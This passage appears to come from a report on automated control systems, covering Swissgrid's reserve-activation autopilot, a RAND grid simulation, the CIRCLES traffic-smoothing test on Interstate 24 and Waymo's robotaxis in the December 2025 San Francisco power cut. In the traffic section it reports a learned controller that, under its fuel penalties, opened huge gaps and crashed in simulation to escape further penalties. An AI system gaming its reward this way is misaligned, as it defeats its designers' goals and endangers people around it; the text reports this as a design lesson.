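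Secondary control provides that loop. If the autopilot orders 200 MW and the shortage turns out to be 250 MW, primary reserves cover the other 50 MW until secondary reserves take over. If the forecast had the wrong sign and the autopilot ordered an extra 150 MW when the country already had a surplus of 150 MW, the surplus would grow to 300 MW, more than the secondary reserves could absorb. Because the faster loops have limited capacity, the size of the autopilot's orders matters as well as their average accuracy.

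Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the project grew out of several master's theses. The first version only advised operators, who asked why a machine should suddenly do better than people who had activated reserves for decades. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, and use of the tool rose. Swissgrid then moved from advice to direct control, as Google did with its cooling system. It developed the automatic version and put it into operation between January and May 2025. The *Balancing Roadmap* dates its introduction to April.

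By November 2025 the autopilot was carrying out 96 per cent of activations, according to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025). In its results for 2025, Swissgrid (2026) says the system activates reserves automatically only "up to a certain threshold". Operators presumably still decide on larger orders, so the remaining 4 per cent of activations may include the most important ones. Steiner writes that operators also keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the autopilot's results.

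### Twenty million or tens of millions

The November 2025 talk compared the autopilot with the system operators as follows.

| | Operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast (MW) | 81 | 51 |
| Tertiary and other slow reserves activated (GW) | 240 | 302 |
| Secondary reserves activated (GW) | 192 | 139 |
| Counter-activations (GW) | 51 | 56 |
| Projected annual cost (€ million) | 256 | 198 |

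The autopilot buys more of the cheaper, slower reserves in advance, which reduces the need for expensive secondary reserves. Sometimes it buys too much, and other reserves then have to offset the excess. These counter-activations rose by about 10 per cent, but the projected cost still fell by 23 per cent. Swissgrid called this the riskier but economically optimal path.

The company's savings are harder to establish from its published figures. In its results for 2025, Swissgrid reported savings of around €20 million in that year, and Swissinfo's *Swissgrid reports lower 2025 profit and invests in grids* repeated the figure. Bult and Zumwald, the company's chairman and chief executive, suggested a larger amount in the annual report, writing in *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future* that the autopilot had already saved "tens of millions of francs". The French text of Swissgrid's *Jahresbericht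 2025* gives the figure as several tens of millions, without naming a currency.

At 2025 exchange rates, €20 million was about 19 million francs. The editorial is most likely describing the same estimate loosely. It also gives no period, so its figure could include the first months of 2026. The €20 million figure is better to use because it has both a currency and a period.

It is still well below the talk's projection of €58 million a year, which would come to about €39 million over the eight months the autopilot ran in 2025. Prices may account for some of the gap. ElCom, the Swiss electricity regulator, has data showing that very expensive quarter-hours became much rarer from May 2025 (Egli, 2026, *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026*), so there may have been less to save.

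Comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the autopilot's effect. Swissgrid's procurement costs fell by 222 million francs in 2025, and the company names the autopilot among the main reasons, but 19 million francs is less than a tenth of that. Activations of secondary reserves were 22 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but the autopilot ran for only about six of those months, and Swissgrid (2026) attributes only part of the fall to it. Solar forecasts had also improved, and ElCom's price cap of €1,000 per megawatt-hour, which Primeo dates to March 2025, lowered costs.

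### When traders correct the same error

A change in market rules made the autopilot's task harder. Swiss suppliers and traders work through balance groups, accounts that compare scheduled electricity flows with actual ones. Until the end of 2025, the rules mainly encouraged each group to balance its own account. Swissgrid's *New pricing mechanism for balancing energy from 2026* (2025) announced a single price that rewards groups for helping to balance the whole country. When Switzerland is short of power, a group with a surplus now receives the same price that a group with a deficit pays. Trading groups may deliberately hold a surplus or deficit of up to 50 MW, depending on their collateral.

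Traders and the autopilot might both correct the same error. Suppose the autopilot forecasts a shortage of 200 MW and orders 200 MW, while traders expect the same shortage and add 150 MW. The country then has a surplus of 150 MW. In November 2025 the forecasting model needed two years of past data, none of which included the traders' reaction, so the new rule would cause a distribution shift. A model trained only on recent data would predict the reactions better but do worse in other situations. The developers therefore considered combining several models.

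The first results under the new price were good. According to Egli, from January to April the imbalance exceeded 500 MW in 230 quarter-hours in 2024, 179 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. About 20 of the roughly 60 eligible trading groups took part. Each month, 70 to 74 per cent of the volume they moved helped to balance the country, and in April they reduced the average imbalance by 37 per cent. Some of the improvement in costs came earlier, however. According to ElCom, the cost of control energy was far lower in January 2026 than in January 2025, but close to its level in December 2025, before the new price applied.

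The remaining imbalance became harder to forecast. It changed sign 23.5 times a day on average, up from 19.7, and its autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before) fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Swissgrid calls this "more chaos" in its slides, but it could happen without traders and the autopilot overcorrecting. Suppose the imbalance consists of a slow, predictable part that hardly changes between measurements and a fast part that is random each time. At an autocorrelation of 0.85, the slow part makes up 85 per cent of the variance. If traders shrink the slow part by a third and leave the fast part alone, the autocorrelation falls to 0.72 without any oscillation.

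Egli reports more direct evidence of harmful interaction. Every week, traders' positions added up to sudden changes of more than 150 MW. Traders also often pushed in the wrong direction, in one example by more than 90 MW, which could be dangerous when the grid is already under strain. The developers responded by automatically selecting the best forecasting model, letting models specialise in the newest patterns, and accounting for the risk that an activation will need correcting.

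The autopilot also depends on reports of the traders' positions, which reach it one minute after each quarter-hour begins. Many trades appeared in these reports late or not at all. From 23 June 2026, Swissgrid planned to rely on the power exchange's records when they differed from the reports. A controller that receives wrong information about what other controllers are doing can overcorrect even if its own forecast is sound.

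### Why stable controllers can be unstable together

The gains of separate controllers add up. In the governor example with measurements one step old, the stability limit was a gain of 1. In late 2025 Swissgrid published the country's imbalance about 15 minutes late, or one trading interval. Suppose that in each interval every trader changes its position by 5 per cent of the last published imbalance. With 20 traders the combined gain is 1, and with 30 it is 1.5. Each trader acting alone would be at a twentieth of the stability limit, and it could not tell from its own results that the group was unstable. Real traders do not all follow the same rule, but Egli notes that most try to react to short-term changes in the weather, so their actions are likely to be correlated.

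Position limits would keep such swings from growing forever, but the 60 trading groups together could still move about 2,000 MW, more than twice Switzerland's secondary and tertiary reserves combined. Publishing the imbalance sooner, as Swissgrid planned, would raise the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, but it could also attract more traders, which would raise the loop's actual gain.

### RAND's game of generators and aggregators

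Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, studied a related question in simulation. They adapted a 2020 model with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and pay the cost. Load aggregators decide how much power their customers use and earn a benefit from it. All of them also pay a penalty if total supply and demand do not match. The model measures welfare as

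welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − *λ* × |mismatch|

where *λ* is large enough to make the mismatch matter to everyone.

At each step, the model picks one player at random, who may choose a new action unless a simulated network fault has cut that player off. The probability of each action is proportional to *e*^(*Tu*), where *u* is the player's payoff and *T* sets how strongly the player prefers high payoffs. Players therefore usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose any action, while those without it could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each kind, or to six players of only one kind, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

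With one or three AI operators of each kind, welfare rose to about −15,000, close to the best the model can reach. With three of each, welfare reached that level quickly and stayed fairly stable. With more AI operators, welfare rose faster at first, but more runs then fell towards a poor equilibrium at about −4.5 million. Large mistakes are hard to repair in the game because players move one at a time, and the next player may be of the wrong kind, be unable to compensate, or make a mistake of its own.

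When the researchers restricted AI operators to small changes as well, welfare settled at about −970,000. This prevented the collapse, but welfare was still about 65 times further below zero than in the best runs. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better. They recommend human oversight, limits on the range of actions, or using AI where its mistakes would have little effect.

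### A result about step size

This conclusion is complicated by the original model, in which every player could already choose any action. Tapia and colleagues kept that rule for operators with AI and restricted those without it. A grid run entirely by AI operators is therefore the same as the original model, which drifted before they changed anything. They could not fully reproduce the published results. Their version had a second, much better state near zero, and most runs that began to leave it ended in the poor equilibrium and never returned. The experiment is better described as showing that cautious players stabilised an already unstable model than that AI made it unstable.

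The rule for choosing actions also makes operators with more options more likely to choose badly. Suppose the best action has a weight of 1 and each poor action a weight of 0.0025. An operator with two poor options picks one of them about 0.5 per cent of the time, but this rises to 20 per cent with 100 poor options. Oddly, the simulated AI operator can assess every action but is no better at avoiding the bad ones.

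Tapia and colleagues also modelled AI that decides more often, loses its connection less often, or is more likely to choose the best action. Tested separately, none of these abilities caused the collapse. But they kept everything else at the level of operators without AI, so all the players made only small changes, and those runs cannot show whether better choices would have made large changes safe. The restricted run appears to have kept only some of AI's other advantages, so it may not isolate the effect of step size.

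Across all the runs, welfare was stable when everyone made small changes and tended to collapse when many players could make large ones, whether or not the researchers called those players AI. The model would give the same result for human operators who made large changes. It cannot show the overcorrection that Swissgrid fears, because only one player moves at a time. It also leaves out overloaded lines and spreading failures. A RAND article for general readers describes the work as simulations of "a working power grid", which is much too strong. Tapia and colleagues limit their findings to this model and algorithm.

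### What rate limits can and cannot do

A rate limit restricts how much a controller may change its output in a given time. Suppose the 30 traders with a combined gain of 1.5 may together change their positions by at most 2 units per interval. An initial imbalance of 8 then goes to 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0, 2, 2, 0, −2 and continues to swing between −2 and 2. The rate limit stops the swings from growing but does not make the loop stable, whereas lowering the combined gain to 0.5 would let the imbalance settle at zero.

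Rate limits also slow the response to real failures. If a disturbance adds 3 units per interval, traders who can remove only 2 will fall further behind until other reserves help. A rate limit also helped sustain the final oscillation in the X-15 crash. Rate limits are safest where a faster control loop can handle sudden events.

German solar panels show that simple automatic devices can cause the same kind of trouble as learned ones. Grid rules once required many inverters to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there were few of them, but by 2011 a small surplus of power could have made so many disconnect at once that the resulting shortage would have exceeded Europe's primary reserves. Germany changed the rules so that new inverters would reduce their output gradually, and later required owners to modify many of the older ones. The solution did not require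 making any inverter more intelligent.

Swissgrid has proposed similar measures. Before the new price took effect, it advised balance groups to change their positions in fractions to prevent oscillations, in effect asking each group to lower its gain. It has also recommended limits on how quickly solar inverters change their power. Swissgrid considered treating traders' position changes as ten-minute ramps when calculating their bills, as it does for some other groups. According to Egli, this would have added only about 0.5 per cent to traders' total costs, and Swissgrid left the rule unchanged for the time being. Traders who make the imbalance worse for long enough should lose money and leave the market, and Swissgrid is building a monitoring system to penalise them further. But financial losses may come too late to prevent a sudden swing, because the bills arrive weeks later.

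Swissgrid will also have to coordinate its own controllers. Its job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) describes plans to turn the autopilot into a family of interdependent learning and optimisation modules, with engineers responsible for individual modules. Testing each module alone would not be enough, because modules that are stable alone could be unstable together, as traders can be.

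## Smoothing traffic waves with automated cars

Drivers on a busy road can each act sensibly and still disrupt traffic together, just as Swiss electricity traders could destabilise the grid. A driver who follows a steady car soon settles at a steady speed and distance, but a long line of such drivers can turn a slight change in speed into a stop-and-go wave, in which cars brake, crawl and speed up again although nothing blocks the road. Researchers have tried to damp these waves by controlling only a few of the cars, first on a circular track and later in the morning rush hour near Nashville, Tennessee.

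### How a jam forms without an accident

Sugiyama and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2008. They spaced about 20 cars evenly around a circular road and had the drivers follow one another. There were no junctions, narrow points or lane changes, yet small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam then travelled backwards around the circle, because cars left it at the front while others joined at the back.

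A simple model explains the growth. In the optimal velocity model, which Lee, Wang and colleagues describe in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), each driver has a desired speed *V* that rises with the gap *s* to the car ahead, and adjusts the actual speed *v* towards it:

*v*′ = (*V*(*s*) − *v*)/*τ*

The time constant *τ* is longer for drivers who adjust more slowly. If a driver wants to stay *T* seconds behind the next car, *V* rises by 1/*T* metres per second for every extra metre of gap. Behind a car at constant speed, any deviation dies away, whatever the values of *T* and *τ*. If the speed of the car ahead swings at an angular frequency *ω*, the follower's speed swings too, and the ratio of the second swing to the first is

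gain = 1/√((1 − *Tτω*²)² + *T*²*ω*²)

A line of cars is string stable if the gain from each car's speed variation to the next car's is at most 1 at every frequency. Multiplying out the square shows that this model meets the condition only if *T* is at least 2*τ*. A driver who wants to stay 1.4 seconds behind therefore needs a time constant of 0.7 seconds or less. With a time constant of 1.2 seconds, swings that repeat about every 13 seconds grow by a factor of 1.1 from one car to the next. A variation of 1 km/h then becomes 2.6 km/h after ten cars, 6.7 km/h after 20 and 45 km/h after 40, enough to bring slow traffic to a halt.

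### Cruise control can amplify waves too

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and a set distance behind another car. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues recorded how a 2015 luxury electric car with such a system followed another vehicle. They fitted models to its shortest and longest distance settings, and both were string unstable. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) extended the tests to seven cars on sale in the United States and found them all string unstable.

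Gunter and colleagues found that even a moderately long, string-unstable line of cars on cruise control damped some disturbances. In the example with a gain of 1.1, the car amplifies swings that take longer than about 9 seconds and damps faster ones.

The optimal velocity model also shows that a manufacturer could make a system string stable by shortening its time constant or lengthening its time gap. The time constant can be at most 0.6 seconds with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, but up to 1 second with a gap of 2 seconds. However, drivers may dislike long gaps, and Lee and colleagues note that manufacturers design these systems mainly for safety and comfort, not for traffic flow.

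### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the ring-road experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). One car could control its own speed while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that those drivers would not smooth the waves themselves.

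In the first run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds the team switched on FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that holds a chosen speed unless the car ahead is too close. A steady car lets a gap open while the car ahead speeds up, then lets it shrink when that car slows, so the drivers behind have less reason to brake. The rule worked best at 7.5 m/s, close to the average speed of the traffic. At 8 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, and a wave returned.

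In the second run, a trained driver imitated the rule by watching the speedometer. In the third, a controller calculated the target speed itself by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares traffic just after the wave appeared with traffic during the best period of control in each run.

| | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Averaging controller |
|---|---|---|---|
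| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

FollowerStopper cut the speed variation by 81 per cent and fuel use by more than 40 per cent. The same drivers produced waves before the team switched it on and after they switched it off, which is strong evidence that one car can damp a wave. The size of the effect is less certain, because each method had only one run. When the team lowered FollowerStopper's target speed from 8 back to 7.5 m/s, the speed variation fell only to 1.14 m/s, not to the earlier 0.64 m/s. The trained driver also succeeded, which shows that the benefit comes from steady driving and does not require automation.

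The averaging controller had an advantage on the ring that it would not have on a highway. During its last lap, it had driven through all the traffic, including the cars now in front of it. On an open road, a car's past speed contains much less information about the traffic a kilometre ahead.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

CIRCLES, a research consortium whose main partners are four American universities, tested the idea on Interstate 24 in the week of 14 November 2022. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the consortium's general goal was to make freeway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient. The fleet had 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues. Only speed and following distance were automated, and a person steered each car.

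A central speed planner sent each car a target speed. Its main data source was INRIX, a commercial traffic service that supplied the average speed across all lanes for road segments about half a mile long. These data were about three minutes old, and in that time a wave moving backwards at 18 km/h travels 900 metres, more than the length of a segment. The planner therefore predicted current speeds from the old data and added reports that the controlled cars sent every second. It then averaged these estimates over a stretch of road ahead, so a car's target speed began to fall before the car reached slow traffic. Near a standing bottleneck, a component trained by reinforcement learning set a lower speed upstream to spread the traffic out.

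On the Nissans, a learned controller turned the target into cruise-control settings for maximum speed and time gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds). A circuit board entered these settings by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The controller received the car's speed, the planner's targets, recent speeds and accelerations, and a signal showing whether another car was within about 80 metres. The team left out the exact distance so that the controller could work on cars that did not share this measurement.

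Lee and colleagues also describe a hand-designed controller for the Toyotas in the fleet, which accepted direct acceleration commands. It calculates one acceleration for reaching the target speed, another that anticipates the movements of the car ahead, and a third for safety, and applies the lowest. The safety part uses the speed

*v*(safe) = √(2*b*(*s* − *s*₀ + *v*(lead)²/(2*b*(lead))))

where *s*₀ is a minimum distance, *v*(lead) is the speed of the car ahead, and *b* and *b*(lead) are the hardest braking of the two cars. If both can brake at 5 m/s² and the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, that car needs 40 metres to stop. With 20 metres of spare gap, the follower has 60 metres, so its safe speed is 24.5 m/s. This is the same stopping-distance calculation as in the barrier function for a car approaching a wall, and it also relies on knowing the brakes and their delay.

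The learned controller had a simpler safety wrapper. Software kept the maximum speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The factory cruise control still managed the distance to the car ahead. This resembles runtime assurance, with the factory system as the trusted part, although the team relied on the manufacturer's testing rather than a proof.

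This arrangement may have forced the learned controller to damp waves through a factory system that amplifies them, since field tests had found other factory systems to be string unstable. Lowering the maximum speed can avoid the problem, because the car then falls back until the factory system no longer reacts to the car ahead.

### Training on recorded drives

The team based its simulations on recorded drives because simulating every car on the highway would have been slow and hard to calibrate. They drove an instrumented car along the route and recorded its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The training set contained 60 westbound drives, totaling 8.8 hours and 772 km. In each simulation, a lead car replayed one drive, and the controlled car followed it. Behind them came a line of simulated human drivers whose settings made them string unstable.

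Training on recorded drives narrows the simulation gap in one respect, because the lead car moves exactly as a real one did. But the drives were recorded in traffic without a large controlled fleet. If controlled cars change the waves, they cause a distribution shift, because each one then meets traffic unlike its training data.

The reward was difficult to get right, partly because a car with no limit on its gap to the car in front uses the least fuel by stopping. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues report that an early controller, penalised for its own fuel use and acceleration, opened very large gaps and crashed in the simulator to avoid further penalties. Adding penalties for extreme gaps did not stop the crashes. They stopped in a version that also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, looked further ahead and received the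 recent speeds of the car in front. The controlled car still stayed as far back as the rules allowed until the team added a small penalty for the gap.

### Did learning beat the hand-designed controller?

Before the test, the team compared its candidate controllers in the simulator, with each controlling 4 per cent of the cars. The table gives results with one of the two versions of the speed planner. The hand-designed column covers six variants of the Toyota controller, adapted to use cruise-control settings.

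| Simulated traffic | Human drivers only | Hand-designed | Learned, as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves: fuel economy (miles per gallon) | 37.9 | 39.7 to 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Bottleneck: fuel economy (miles per gallon) | 33.6 | 34.0 to 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Bottleneck: throughput (cars per hour) | 525 | 592 to 596 | 602 |
| Free-flowing: average speed (mph) | 71.9 | 60.8 to 63.5 | 72.2 |

In traffic with waves, the learned controller cut fuel use per mile by 23 per cent, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the hand-designed controllers. At the bottleneck, the best hand-designed controller used slightly less fuel than the learned one. In free-flowing traffic, the hand-designed controllers slowed everyone down, which saved fuel but made trips longer.

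The learned controller avoided that mistake only because of a hand-written rule. It had two neural networks, and the low-speed one, used alone, slowed free-flowing traffic to 47 mph, so the engineers switched to the other network above 60 mph. They could have given the hand-designed controllers a similar switch. The comparison also used very few recorded drives and has no error range. The conversion to cruise-control settings may have weakened controllers designed to command acceleration.

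Learned control therefore performed better in simulated waves, but no field comparison shows that it did so on the highway. In a separate comparison over ten simulated scenarios, a hand-designed controller with live data on the traffic ahead saved 16.6 per cent of energy on average. A neural network trained to copy it without those data saved 14.5 per cent. Because the network needs less information, it could be more useful on roads without a good traffic feed.

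### What the cameras recorded

The full Nissan fleet ran under learned control with no reported fault on only one day of the highway test. On Monday most of the cars ran the factory cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The learned controller ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday, when the planner's server was offline for about 10 minutes, and on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. By Friday the team had fixed the server, and 100 cars took part.

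I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on poles along 4.2 miles of the highway, recorded the traffic. Software tracked each vehicle and calculated its speed and acceleration, producing about 600,000 trajectories each morning. Many were fragments of longer trips, and the average length was only 311 metres. Models then estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. Lee and colleagues report that these models were accurate to within 4 per cent on flat roads when compared with more detailed software, rather than with measured fuel use.

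Jang and colleagues compared traffic close behind a controlled car with traffic further back, because they could not know how the traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars and considered the days too different to compare. From Wednesday to Friday, average speed, speed variation and calculated fuel use all rose with distance from the nearest controlled car ahead. In slow traffic on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m., a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.23 within 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres behind.

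That is a 29 per cent reduction in the product of two variances, those of speed and acceleration. If both variances fell by the same proportion, each standard deviation would be only about 8 per cent smaller, far less than the 81 per cent reduction on the ring. The researchers give no margin of error and call their findings preliminary.

The fuel result is harder to interpret because it is measured in fuel per second, and the traffic close behind controlled cars was also slower. Fuel use per second can fall while fuel use per kilometre rises. For example, a car that burns 2 grams per second at 20 m/s uses 100 grams per kilometre, but at 1.8 grams per second and 17 m/s it uses 106. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a post by the Berkeley team, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent, but even if that is right, it applies only to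 traffic near the controlled cars, not to the whole highway.

Some field evidence also supports the hand-designed controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car using it in one of the four lanes reduced speed oscillations and differences in speed between vehicles. The two controllers ran on different cars in different traffic, so these results cannot show which was better.

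### Why the highway result is weaker

Drivers on the ring could not change lanes, but on a highway they can move into the gap that a controlled car needs to absorb a wave. If the speed of the car ahead swings by 5 m/s either side of the average once a minute, the controlled car needs a gap that varies by about 95 metres to hold a constant speed. A driver who moves into that gap makes the controlled car brake, which can start a new wave. Drivers can also overtake the controlled car, after which it no longer affects them.

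There were also too few controlled cars to expect a large effect. On the ring, one car in 21 or 22 was controlled, or nearly 5 per cent. On I-24, the controlled fleet supplied only about 1 per cent of the recorded data points, although its share was higher at the busiest times. If a controlled car cuts a disturbance to a fifth of its size, and each driver behind amplifies it by a factor of 1.1, the disturbance returns to its original size after 17 cars. At 1 per cent, about 99 ordinary cars would separate one controlled car from the next.

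Without a controlled comparison, other differences could explain the pattern behind the cars. The organisers assigned the cars to particular lanes, and drivers returned to base once traffic eased, so stretches of road near a controlled car may have differed from the rest anyway. Repeating the distance calculation for Monday, when many of the same cars ran the factory cruise control, would help test this. If the pattern appeared then too, the learned controller could not be its only cause.

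Jang and colleagues compared the speeds recorded on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, despite their warning about such comparisons. They write in the text that speeds varied least on Friday, but in a figure caption that the standard deviation tended to be higher on Friday than on Tuesday. Whichever is correct, Tuesday is a poor baseline because the weather was bad.

### Later studies of the same road

Later research has used the corridor to study other ways of smoothing traffic. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that sets speed limits there. This approach reaches every driver who obeys the limits and does not depend on a few cars keeping a gap open. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 trajectories reconstructed from camera data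 to study how far smoothing waves could reduce emissions. Because it studies potential reductions, its results would not show how much the CIRCLES cars achieved.

*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) calculated the share of congestion that ideal speed control could remove from a 5.6 km stretch of the road. Across eight congested days, the share ranged from 17 to 89 per cent, or half a minute to two minutes per vehicle. On 28 November, control would have raised the average speed in the upstream half from 44 to 65 km/h and left the downstream half almost unchanged. On 2 December, it would have cleared the congestion in both halves.

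Such differences make a five-day test hard to interpret. If fuel use per mile varied by 10 per cent from day to day and the controlled cars reduced it by 5 per cent, researchers would need about 60 days with control and 60 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. Alternating the two daily, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling systems, would also keep seasonal changes in traffic from skewing the comparison.

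## Hazard analysis and the driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat, unlike the Interstate 24 experiment, in which every car had a person at the wheel. Waymo's software sends a question to remote staff when a decision needs checking. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent more questions than the staff could answer in time. Some waited at junctions for a reply, blocking buses and an ambulance. Such problems can occur without any part of a car breaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding them in advance by looking for failures of control as well as failures of parts.

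### Accidents without a broken part

Two older methods of hazard analysis are based on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a pump is out of action on one day in 100 and its backup on one day in 1,000, the calculated rate for both being out is one day in 100,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If the pumps share a power supply, both could be out far more often.

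Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents also come from inadequate control. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers, whether machines, people or organisations, that keep it within safety constraints. An accident happens when the controllers fail to enforce a constraint, which may be because a part broke, feedback came late or two controllers worked against each other. In the X-15 crash, a faulty motor produced the electrical noise, but the flight controller then kept the thrusters off because its gain was low, as its designers had specified.

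In *Cybersafety*, Khan and Madnick collect the usual criticisms of the older methods. FMEA considers single failures and misses those caused by interactions, while fault trees deal poorly with human and organisational factors. Leveson also objects to the use of probabilities in such analyses, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely a design flaw is.

### The four steps at a power plant

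Khan and Madnick analysed an industrial site with a 21 MW gas turbine, using a variant of STPA extended to cover deliberate attacks. The turbine meets about 60 per cent of the site's electricity demand, and the local grid supplies the rest.

Analysts start by identifying losses, which are outcomes the owners cannot accept, such as the destruction of the generator. They then list hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad conditions, such as a generator voltage too high for the insulation. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the voltage must not exceed what the insulation can withstand.

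In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. At this site, an operator sets targets with advice from an outside company's energy management system. A turbine controller adjusts the output, an automatic regulator controls the generator's voltage, and protective relays open circuit breakers when a measurement leaves its range.

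The third step is to look for four ways each command could be unsafe. Suppose the command is "raise the voltage". The regulator might not give the command when the voltage is sagging, or might give it when the voltage is already high. It might give the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. Or it might stop raising the voltage too soon or continue for too long.

The fourth step looks for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. Often the controller's process model, its picture of the plant's current state, is wrong. For example, a voltage regulator that receives a false low reading will raise a voltage that is already too high. In other scenarios, the command is correct but the equipment does not carry it out. Khan and Madnick include attackers as a possible cause of both kinds of scenario.

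They found that an attack on the regulator could destroy the generator within seconds, and that a relay costing about $6,000 could prevent the loss of the generator, which is worth about $11 million. The relay therefore pays for itself if it has more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of ever saving the generator. This is a good reason to buy the relay but weaker evidence for STPA, because an FMEA that listed "regulator output stuck high" as a failure might have led to the same purchase.

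Direct comparisons of the methods are few and small. In a 2015 experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision avoidance system. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but this measure suited STPA, which Leveson designed with software in mind. Beginners needed more time with STPA, and the students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA to a car's forward-collision system that they had already analysed with STPA, and concluded that the results were similar. Neither study could test whether an analysis made before a system enters service identifies the accidents that later happen.

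### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The power cut did begin with a broken part. At about 1:04 pm, an electrical arc started a fire in the switchgear of a substation belonging to the utility PG&E. Exponent, an engineering firm that PG&E hired to investigate, concluded in May 2026 that an insulating board had most likely failed, partly because of moisture and dirt. The cubicle had a heater to limit humidity, but it was probably off because its designers had set it to run only when both breakers in the cell were open, and one was closed. Exponent had yet to report on the root cause.

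According to PG&E (2025), the power cut peaked two hours after it began, when about 130,000 customers had no power. PG&E had reconnected about 95,000 of them by 11 pm and reconnected the last on Tuesday morning.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the reply. At about 5 pm, the number of requests began to rise well above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

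Waymo does not say why the surge came then. By 5 pm the power had been out for almost four hours, and the number of customers affected had peaked around 3 pm, so the number of dark signals alone cannot explain it. The sun sets at about 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, and poor light or heavier traffic may have made the junctions harder to judge.

The city's records show that the cars caused trouble earlier. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other units through. At 5:14 pm an ambulance set out for an address south of Market Street, and a stationary Waymo car delayed it by 40 minutes. At 5:32 pm a fire broke out in Chinatown, and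 another car blocked one of the crews. The city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at once, but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo's emergency hotline.

By then, Mayor Daniel Lurie had started texting Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). She replied at 8:24 pm that all the reported locations were clear.

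SFMTA found 42 separate reports of robotaxi incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had stopped. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA thinks its count is too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also warns that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

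Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had documented at least four.

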